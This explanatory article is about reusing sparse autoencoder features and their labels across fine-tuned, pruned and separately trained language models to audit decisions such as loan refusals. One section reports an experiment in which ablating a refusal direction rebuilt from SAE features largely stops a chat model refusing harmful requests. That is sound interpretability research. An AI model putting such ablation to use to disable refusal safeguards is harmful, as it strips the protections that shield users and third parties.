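# Transferring Sparse Autoencoder Features Between Language Models to Audit Explanations

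## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and why reuse one on another model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each of the language model's internal states as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features are active on texts that have something obvious in common, so people can label them in plain language. For example, a demonstration in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public release of such dictionaries, has a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails that is active on words such as "Nigerian Prince" and "defrauding".

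An SAE learns from the activity of one model, so a new model normally needs a new SAE. Researchers have therefore started to transfer features and their labels from one model (the source) to another (the target). This appeals to anyone who has to explain a model's output, such as a lender who refuses a loan or a hospital that ranks patients by urgency. The risk is that a label that was right on the source model can be wrong on the target.

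### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a vector of numbers for each token, and each layer of the model adds its own contribution to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, and suggests that this may be why small errors there damage the model's predictions so much. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) uses four models of roughly a billion parameters each. Three have activations of 2,048 numbers, and one has activations of 1,152.

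A single number or neuron (one unit of the network) usually doesn't stand for just one concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. With only two neurons for three colours, at least one neuron has to respond to more than one colour.

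Overlapping directions interfere with each other, so the scheme works only because most concepts are absent from most texts and two overlapping directions are seldom in use together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) trained tiny networks on artificial data, for example giving them two dimensions to hold five concepts, and varied how rare the concepts were. When the concepts were rare, the networks represented more of them than they had dimensions. SAEs depend on the hypothesis, which is well supported but unproven, that large language models do the same.

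### The equations, and a case small enough to do by hand

An SAE has an encoder, which scores every feature on an activation $x$, a sparsity rule, which discards most of the scores, and a decoder, which adds up the directions of the features that remain. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this form:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

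TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The list $z$ holds the activity of each feature, $b$ is a constant offset, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b$ to make the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ small over many tokens. Older SAEs keep every positive score and add a penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ to the loss. As a side effect, this shrinks all activities towards zero. The SAEs of Lieberum and colleagues learn a separate cut-off for each feature instead. Dictionaries are large. Ognev and colleagues use 32,768 features with 128 active at a time, and Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

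Each feature has two directions. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ writes it back into the activation. Both matter for reuse, because the encoder direction determines when the feature is active and the decoder direction determines what happens when an experimenter removes the feature (ablation) or adds more of it (steering).

Suppose that activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three features, A, B and C, with writing directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Each feature's detecting direction equals its writing direction, the offset is zero, and $k = 1$. For the activation $x = (1, 2)$, the scores are 1 for A, 2 for B, and $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$ for C. TopK keeps only C, so the SAE represents two nonzero numbers with one active feature. The reconstruction is $2.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76)$, and the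 squared error is $0.32^2 + 0.24^2 = 0.16$.

With $k = 2$, the same dictionary also uses B, which has a score of 2. The reconstruction becomes $(1.32, 3.76)$ and the error rises to 3.2, because B and C overlap and this encoder counts the shared part twice. Gao and colleagues found a similar effect in real SAEs. Raising $k$ slightly above its training value still improved the reconstruction, but raising $k$ further made the reconstruction substantially worse. The sparsity rule is therefore part of what defines a feature, and anyone who reuses the directions must also reuse the rule.

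### Where labels come from

After training, a feature has an index number but no name. To name features, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave a second language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and prompted it to describe what the snippets had in common. Given phrases such as "will return to", "were forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", it described the pattern as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal.

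A feature's label depends on which snippets it is based on. Many labels are based on the snippets that activate the feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that these labels are concise and specific, but they fit the strongest activations and miss many weaker ones. Labels based on snippets from the whole range of activation strengths cover more, but are sometimes too broad to be informative. For some features, no description of the input works well. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, though the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a newer method in which a language model puts the feature's direction into words without using example texts.

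A feature's label, whatever method produced it, is a hypothesis that can fail on text unlike the text it was based on. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found that features with labels about meaning missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as within English.

### Measuring the reconstruction

The commonest measure of an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares its errors with those of a lazy rival that always guesses the average activation $\bar{x}$:

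$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always predicting the average activation. If the average activation in the hand-worked case were $(0, 0)$, its single token would have an FVU of $0.16 / 5 = 0.032$. Many papers report "explained variance", which is $1 - \text{FVU}$.

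A small error can still remove something on which the model's output depends. Researchers therefore put $\hat{x}$ in the place of $x$, let the remaining layers run, and look at the predictions. Cross-entropy (CE) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next, so lower is better. The share of it that the SAE recovers is

$$\text{CE recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

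where "clean" is the untouched model and "ablated" is the model with the activation wiped out. A score of 1 means that predictions are as good as before. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole probability distribution over next tokens before and after the replacement, with zero for no change. It catches shifts among the other candidate tokens that CE can miss. For SAEs trained directly on their four models (native SAEs), Ognev and colleagues report mean values of 0.831 for explained variance, 0.963 for CE recovered and 0.274 for KL divergence. Borrowed features have to compete with figures like these.

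CE recovered makes SAEs look better than they are, because wiping out the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2%, but with it in place GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports an SAE on Gemma 2 2B that scored 92.2% but raised cross-entropy by 0.579. In natural logarithms, that rise means the probability of the correct next token falls, on a geometric average, to about 56% of what it was. Scores also depend on the baseline. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used benchmark, replaces the activation with zeros, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains, while Ognev and colleagues replace it with the average activation, so their percentages can't be compared.

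*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ranks explained variance, KL and cross-entropy scores as the benchmark results that stand out most clearly from training noise. But Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the directions in the data. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, so they could count how many an SAE found. In their more realistic setting, where some directions were common and most were rare, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the best design, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains any particular rare concept, and the vocabulary of a loan file is fairly rare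 in ordinary web text.

### What reuse saves

Lieberum and colleagues produced more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. This took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. After Google released Gemma 3, the work was repeated for the new models, and Google DeepMind puts the storage for this second suite at about 110 petabytes. The Qwen models have their own suite, *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

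Labels are an additional cost, and checking them costs more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs $200. In their two main checks, a language model uses only the label to predict which texts, or which tokens, activate the feature. At their prices, each check would cost roughly $6,000 or $7,000 per million features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labelling 540 features cost about $5 and scoring the labels cost $45. Revising each label over several rounds cost 34 times as much as a single attempt in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), but still only $0.006 per feature.

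Reuse may save only a modest amount on a single audit. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train an SAE for one layer of a model with 2 billion or 8 billion parameters. A lender with an open model of that size could afford a native SAE. It would cost more to have credit experts judge whether a label means what it appears to mean, and the prices above don't include their time. The case for reuse is strongest when experts have already checked a feature in this way, provided that their checks still hold on the new model.

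### A loan file, and three kinds of reuse

Suppose a lender fine-tunes an open language model (trains it further on its own data) to read loan files and recommend approval or refusal. The model recommends refusing one applicant. The lender, which in the United States must give her its reasons, produces an explanation that cites a feature labeled "recent missed payments". Both the feature and its label came from a dictionary learned on another model. The explanation is faithful only if missed payments in her file activated the feature and the feature influenced the recommendation. How far the lender can establish either depends on how the two models are related.

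The lender's model may be a fine-tuned or compressed copy of the source model. Its activations then have the same length and, at first, the same layout, so the old SAE runs on it without conversion. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *Gemma Scope 2*, where they made SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training the base models' SAEs further on chat data. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) examines whether SAEs also transfer to compressed models. The risk is drift, since fine-tuning on loan files may change what activates the feature or what the later layers do with it.

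If the lender's model was trained separately, from its own random starting point, the old directions have no meaning in it without a translation, even if the two models' activations have the same length. Three of the four models in the study by Ognev and colleagues have activations of 2,048 numbers, so a feature from one would run on another without an error message but return nonsense. When they paired individual numbers across models by best correlation, the median correlation was only 0.14. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved whole SAEs between models of different sizes using a stitch, which is a learned linear map plus a constant from one model's activations to the other's. Ognev and colleagues instead trained a single shared dictionary on several models at once. With either method, the lender's explanation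 depends on the translation as well as the label.

The last possibility is that the decision model is closed, as it would be if the lender had rented a commercial model that returns text but not activations. An analyst could feed the same loan file to an open model, find the "recent missed payments" feature active there, and offer this as the reason for the refusal. But that explanation describes how the open model processed the file. FVU, CE recovered and KL divergence under replacement all require access to the decision model's activations, so they can't show whether the decision model did anything similar. Even if an SAE exists for the closed model, the analyst may not be able to use it. OpenAI published a viewer for the features of its GPT-4 SAE, but the SAEs it released for others to run were for GPT-2 small.

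## What would it mean for a feature to keep its meaning?

Suppose the lender moves its "recent missed payments" feature to another model and reports that the feature transfers. This could mean that the feature is active on the same loan files in both models, that its label still predicts which files activate it, or that it still has the same effect on the model's output. Matching activity is the easiest of these to measure, but it doesn't guarantee that the label is still accurate or that the effect is the same, and a faithful explanation needs both.

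### Activity, label and effect can come apart

A common measure of matching activity is the Jaccard index, the number of features active in both of two cases divided by the number active in at least one. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single SAE for several models that represents each activation with 32 active features. When two models read the same text, the index was about 0.6, so roughly 24 of the 32 features were the same. This is good evidence that activity matches, but the evidence that the features also keep their meanings is weaker, since it consists of the top examples for two features, one for cardinal numbers and one for nationalities.

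A feature's activity can transfer perfectly between models even though its label is wrong. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on the name "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the sample texts follows "Hello", an automatic labeller will probably leave out the "Hello", and the label will still get a perfect score on those texts. If a second model has a feature that is active on exactly the same texts, the two features match perfectly, but the label is wrong for both whenever a document mentions "Tom" without "Hello" before it.

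A label can also correctly describe the input that activates a feature without helping to predict the feature's effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature in Gemma 2 that is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it had no useful effect at low and medium strengths, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". By contrast, a feature from a later layer made the model write fluently about hair, although the tokens that activated it most strongly were not the hair-related words it promoted.

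Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and found that few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers mostly reflected the input, while features in the last third mostly promoted particular output words. Their input score only measures whether the tokens that activate a feature are also the ones it promotes, so a feature for an abstract concept could get a low score and still have a good label. But Paulo and colleagues found a similar, weak tendency with ordinary labels. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features whose activity was easier to predict had effects that were, on average, slightly harder to describe. A lender that has verified the label on its own model therefore still needs a separate experiment, such as ablation, to learn whether the feature influences refusals.

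### Scoring a label against a feature's activity

In simulation, the oldest of the usual tests, a language model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token of a text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Researchers have traditionally run this test only on texts that activate the feature, so it doesn't penalise a label that also fits many texts where the feature is inactive.

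Paulo and colleagues instead test the label with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model uses the label to predict which of several texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the right ones are marked. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings correlated best with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). A label that names the right tokens but omits their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which is a reason to run both.

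The detection score, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines it, is accuracy, or the share of held-out texts that the language model judges correctly. Accuracy mixes two kinds of error. To separate them, let $A$ be the texts that activate the feature and $C$ the texts that contain the concept in its label:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|}$$

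A feature has low precision if it is often active when the concept is absent, and low recall (also called low sensitivity) if it is often inactive when the concept is present.

These definitions treat the feature as a detector of the concept, which is how an auditor would use it. Papers that score labels usually treat the label as a predictor of the feature's activity, which swaps precision and recall. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports an average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64 for its labels. This means that about 85% of the test texts that fitted a label activated the feature, but only 64% of the texts that activated the feature fitted the label. For an auditor, the precision is therefore 0.64 and the recall 0.85. The paper attributes the lower figure to the labels' focus on the examples that activate the feature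 most strongly.

All these scores depend on the choice of test texts. The "Tom" label gets a perfect score because the test has no "Tom" without "Hello". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter protocol that adds as many as 50 harder texts per feature, where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar writing direction is active. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* reports an informal check in which language models turned labels into search patterns. About half of the features matched their patterns almost perfectly, while the rest were narrower than their labels to varying degrees.

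Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured recall without using labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked for 10 new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of them activated it. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. People who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, against 83% of those that did activate it, so the quality of the new texts doesn't explain the failures. About 6% of well-labeled features therefore have poor recall on the model they came from, before any transfer. The true share may be higher, because the study excluded rare features and those that needed a long context.

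Comparing a new label with an old one gives weaker evidence than any of these tests. *SAEVerbalizer* can label another model's features after applying a linear map, and its main score is how often a judge model finds that the new label agrees with the existing one. The paper acknowledges that agreement doesn't establish that either label is correct.

### The four FADE measures

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, propose four measures of how well a label fits a feature.

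Clarity tests whether the label is precise enough for a language model to write texts that activate the feature. The model writes texts that express the label, and the test compares the feature's activity on them with its activity on random natural texts. If the written text has the higher activity in a share $p$ of all pairs of one written and one natural text, clarity is $|2p - 1|$. Clarity is 0 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.8 when $p$ is 0.9.

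Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural texts only. The texts come from the whole range of activity levels, and a language model rates whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present in each. The test drops the "partly present" texts as doubtful and compares the other two groups.

Purity measures whether the feature is highly active only when the concept is present, using the same rated texts. The texts are ranked by the feature's activity, and purity is the average precision of that ranking, which combines the precision at every possible cut-off.

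Faithfulness concerns the output. The experimenter sets the feature to various strengths while the model continues random texts, and a language model judges how many continuations express the concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If 10% of continuations mention the concept at zero and 28% do at the best strength, the score is $0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2$.

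A label can pass some of these tests and fail others. Puri and colleagues found a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that had the label "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because new sentences about belts seldom activated the feature. Another feature reacted strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered its label's clarity and purity.

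For 1,000 random features from a Gemma 2 2B dictionary of about 16,000, the labels that Puri and colleagues wrote averaged 0.57 for clarity, 0.78 for responsiveness, 0.69 for purity and 0.17 for faithfulness. Labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, scored lower on a dictionary of about 65,000, averaging 0.29, 0.64, 0.56 and 0.13 respectively. These scores, measured on the features' own model, suggest that a typical label describes the input fairly well but is a poor guide to the output. Results also depend on which labels a study scores. Ognev and colleagues first compare FADE scores only for labels with a clarity of at least 0.9.

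FADE's faithfulness counts how often the model's text expresses the concept, which is much narrower than the faithfulness of an explanation for a decision. A "missed payments" feature might make a model write about missed payments without changing any recommendation. It might also push the model towards refusal without making it mention payments, and would then score zero. Puri and colleagues add that the measure isn't suited to detecting features that suppress a concept.

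More recent evaluations also distinguish input from output. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has one score for whether a label predicts what activates a feature and another for whether it predicts the effect of steering. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that search for features, scores activity, selectivity and steering separately but then averages them. An auditor should look at the separate scores, because a feature can have a high average even if it has no effect on the output.

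### A worked case with 1,000 loan files

Suppose 100 of 1,000 loan files mention a missed payment, and the lender counts the files on which its feature is active.

| | Active, missed payment | Active, no missed payment | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Target model | 60 | 140 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

On the target model, 140 of the 200 files that activate the feature have nothing to do with missed payments. But the lender might not notice if the other 60 activate it most strongly, because the top 20 examples will then all mention a missed payment, as they did on the source model. A random sample of 20 from the 200 active files would include only about six that mention one.

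The same problem can affect a formal score. Suppose a detection test uses the top 20 active files and 20 random inactive ones, and the language model reads every file correctly. The label is right about all 20 active files and about 19 of the inactive ones, so it scores roughly 0.98. If the 20 active files were also chosen at random, the score would be about 0.63 on the target and 0.94 on the source. Average precision also overstates how well the label fits the target. It would be 0.64 over all 1,000 files, because the correct files are at the top of the ranking.

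The lender could raise precision to 1.00 by setting a cut-off just above the feature's weak activity on the 140 wrong files, but recall would stay at 0.60. The feature is inactive on the other 40 files that mention a missed payment, so no cut-off can recover them. Finding them requires checking the feature on every file that mentions a missed payment. If the lender cited the feature whenever it was active, 140 applicants could receive a reason that isn't in their files, while 40 with a real missed payment would not be told about it.

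### The same content in other languages, scripts and wordings

Karne tested how far labels generalise within a single model, Gemma 3 27B, by checking whether a label holds when the same content is written differently. A study that transfers features between models could easily miss this. Serbian suits the test because it has two native scripts, Latin and Cyrillic, with fixed rules for converting one into the other.

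Karne used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, each in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. Each version was paired with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, making 3,600 texts. Karne recorded which of 16,384 features were active on the last token of each text, at every layer.

Features did carry content, since an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average Jaccard index of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The index reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The overlap was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 when an English sentence was reworded, and 0.50 when Serbian was changed to Russian.

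To test the labels, Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia labels described content. Such a label implies the feature should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it wasn't.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, both scripts | Cyrillic rate ÷ Latin rate |
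|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 21.0 | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 21.5 | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 24.1 | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 30.1 | 1.35 |

In deeper layers, the features became more reliable in English and less reliable in Serbian. The difference between the two Serbian scripts can't come from meaning or wording. Karne suggests the features work best on the forms the model saw most in training. This fits the order of the results, but the study doesn't test it directly. Smaller Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern.

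Incomplete labels explain some of these misses. Karne inspected 60 of them by hand and found that 92% of the labels fitted the feature's top examples at least partly, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the rest, the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions for some reason that the label left out. Karne made these judgements alone and could see the layer and script. The selection also favoured English and Russian, so Karne treats the size of the gap with Serbian as an upper bound. A reader of the label would have expected activity that didn't occur, whether the feature was too narrow or the label was incomplete.

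### Loan files and triage notes

For an English-speaking lender or hospital, the most relevant figures are those for English paraphrases, where features missed 7–15% of cases. These paraphrases were mild, with fluent sentences of similar length and the same names, numbers and technical terms. Real files vary far more. A credit report might have "30 days past due" where the applicant's letter has "I fell behind in March when my hours were cut". One nurse might write "SOB x2d" and another "short of breath since Tuesday". Karne didn't test text like this, so the miss rate on it could be well above 15%, but it can't be estimated from these results.

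Some evidence suggests that features can be tied to style. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* describes two English features in Llama 3.2 1B, one for conversational and narrative fragments and one for formal or factual writing. A feature labeled "missed payments" could likewise activate mainly when formal records mention them. Two applicants with the same history might then receive different reasons because one file contains a credit report and the other a handwritten letter.

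Based on Karne's method, the lender can check this directly by writing the same fact in each style found in its files and seeing whether the feature is active on every version in the decision model. It should also include near misses such as "has never missed a payment", and a hospital should include "denies chest pain", because a feature that responds to the phrase alone will be active on these too. This test is needed even after a good result on the source model, because the target model may have learned from a different mix of styles.

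## Do features survive when the same model is fine-tuned or compressed?

The lender in the first section fine-tuned an open model and could run the base model's SAE on it without conversion. This is the most common and easiest kind of reuse. The old SAE usually reconstructs the new model's activations almost as well as the base model's. Individual features are less stable, and the main studies seldom check whether the features' labels are still accurate.

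### Why an old SAE can still work, and how it fails

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only a little, so a direction that represents a concept in the base model tends to represent the same concept in the fine-tuned model. Pruning (setting some weights to zero) and quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits) also preserve the layout of the activations.

Reuse can still fail if some activations become much larger than those the SAE learned from, or if the new model represents something in a direction that the dictionary lacks. Both problems tend to raise the FVU, so an auditor may notice them. An auditor is less likely to notice when the new model uses an old direction for different texts, because the FVU can stay the same while the label becomes wrong.

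The hand-worked dictionary from the first section shows how the active feature can change while the reconstruction error stays the same. With $k = 1$, the activation $(1, 2)$ activated only C, whose direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the squared error was 0.16. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activation for the same token to $(0.4, 2)$. The scores become 0.4 for A, 2 for B and 1.84 for C, so B replaces C. The reconstruction is $(0, 2)$, and the squared error is again 0.16. The old and new activations have a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction, but they share no active feature.

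*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found a milder version of this in a real model. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, with at most 2,000 examples each, and applied the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs unchanged. The cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning was at least 0.96 at all three layers tested. The similarity between feature activities was lower, especially in late layers. After training on a logical-inference task, it was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22. Some of the disrupted features had labels unrelated to the task. These figures show that feature activities can change even when the model's activations stay similar. They don't prove that the features changed their meaning, because a small shift near a feature's cut-off can switch it on or off.

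### The first tests on chat models

Developers make chat models by fine-tuning base models to follow instructions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of three models and swapped them. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base SAE preserved the chat model's predictions about as well as the chat model's own SAE did. The base SAE didn't transfer for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights were unusually different.

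Even the SAEs that transferred successfully failed on a few extremely large activations, mostly at the marker that opens a text and at line breaks. These occurred on about 0.2% of tokens or fewer, but they caused errors that spread through the later layers, so the main comparisons left them out. Training the Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens fixed the problem, whereas training a new SAE had taken 800 million. Kissane and colleagues didn't check whether the adjusted features were as interpretable as those of a new SAE, so a lender that repaired an SAE this way would have to test the feature labels again.

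A course project posted on the Alignment Forum tested narrower fine-tunes and found a similar split. An SAE for Mistral-7B explained 68% of the variance in the base model and 58% in a version fine-tuned for mathematics. A Gemma 2B SAE's explained variance fell from 0.97 in the base model to −10.27 in a version fine-tuned for Python code, which means that the SAE's squared error was about 11 times that of always guessing the average. That version started from the chat model, so it was two rounds of fine-tuning away from the model the SAE was trained on. About a tenth of the sampled features still correlated above 0.8 with their activity in the base model, though this may have been noise.

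### Separating the model from the text

When an SAE trained on a base model reconstructs a chat model's activations poorly, the cause could be the fine-tuning or the different text that chat models usually process. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Feature Drift*. They used six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the base models at three depths, then measured the FVU for the base model on general text, the base model on chats, and the chat model on chats.

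Changing the text raised the FVU by about 5%, and changing the model added another 2–3%. The borrowed SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. The true gap could be larger, because the chat SAEs had a quarter as much training data. The paper doesn't specify whether these percentages are percentage points or proportions of the original FVU, so a 5% rise from an FVU of 0.20 could mean 0.25 or 0.21. The Qwen models lost very little, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

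Most of the loss therefore came from the text, and a lender would face that part even with a native SAE trained on general text. Loan files may well differ from web text more than chats do. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) suggests that this kind of loss occurs because an SAE with a limited number of features, trained on broad text, uses them for the most common patterns. In that paper, SAEs trained only on medical text learned medical features that were more specific and easier to interpret than those in Gemma Scope.

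### Old features with a new role in refusal

Galichin and colleagues argue that the effect of fine-tuning is mostly to change when existing features are active, which they call feature drift. To test this, they ran the same general text through the original and fine-tuned models and kept the tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were about 13–17% of tokens, depending on layer depth.

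On these tokens, the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation had 30–70% of the squared error that results from substituting the base activation. This test is fairly easy to pass, since the selection guarantees that the base activation is a poor substitute. The overlap between features is more informative. The Jaccard index was between 0.1 and 0.5, so of the 100 features active on each token, roughly 18 to 67 were the same in both models.

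Galichin and colleagues' main case study concerns refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier research had found that a single direction in chat models' activations controls whether they refuse harmful requests. They calculated that direction by subtracting the chat model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. They then ranked the base SAE's features by how much more active they were on harmful instructions, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 features were in the top 64 of both rankings.

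Next, they tried to rebuild the refusal direction from the writing directions of each set of 64 features and tested both versions on the chat model. They removed each direction while the model answered 100 harmful requests and added it while the model answered 100 harmless ones.

| | Features ranked in the chat model | Features ranked in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
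| Safe answers to harmful requests after removal | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

Without intervention, the chat model answered all the harmful requests safely. Removing the direction rebuilt from the chat ranking reduced safety about as much as removing the true refusal direction. The base SAE therefore contained features that influence refusal in the chat model, but most of them weren't the features that best separated harmful from harmless instructions in the base model.

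The experiment tested 64 features as a group, so it doesn't establish what any one of them does. The two models also received the instructions in different formats, which may explain part of the difference between the rankings. The experiment also didn't compare the features' labels with their new activity. But if a feature wasn't especially active on harmful requests in the base model, a label written from that model's examples probably wouldn't mention them. Similarly, after fine-tuning on loan decisions, a feature labeled "formal apology" might become active on files that the model is about to refuse. Even if the SAE reconstructed those activations well, the old label would mislead anyone who read it as a reason for the refusal.

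Reusing the base model's SAE can't reveal a concept that its dictionary lacks. Researchers look for concepts that fine-tuning added by training a shared dictionary on the base and fine-tuned models, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) do in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

### Pruned models

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* tests reuse after pruning with Wanda, a method that multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. The experiments removed half of the weights in the pruned parts of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They compared the original SAE with a new one trained on the pruned model, and also with copies of the original SAE that had lost 25% or 50% of their own weights. These are the results for the residual stream at layer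 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| | Original SAE | Original, 25% pruned | Original, 50% pruned | New SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.828 | 0.883 |
| KL divergence | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.189 | 0.219 |

The new SAE explained slightly more variance but disturbed the model's predictions almost twice as much as the original did. Reusing the original therefore worked well here, though the new SAE may have been a weak standard of comparison. The original did worse at the output of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, where it explained 0.631 of the variance, against 0.750 for the new SAE. The study also tested whether SAEs separate concepts such as a city's country and its language, but it didn't check individual labels.

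*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a stronger warning about relying on reconstruction. After pruning with Wanda removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, the official SAE's FVU rose only from 0.011 to 0.024, but the model's perplexity (the exponential of its cross-entropy) rose from 64 to 34,020. The paper concludes that the SAE remains usable at this level of pruning. However, an accurate reconstruction is of little use when the model can barely predict text.

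The FVU probably stayed low because a few dimensions with very large values account for most of the variance in this model's activations. When Borobia and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the unpruned model, they rescaled the activations so that every dimension had equal variance, and the FVU was 0.367. Those SAEs also had a different design, so rescaling may not explain the whole difference in FVU.

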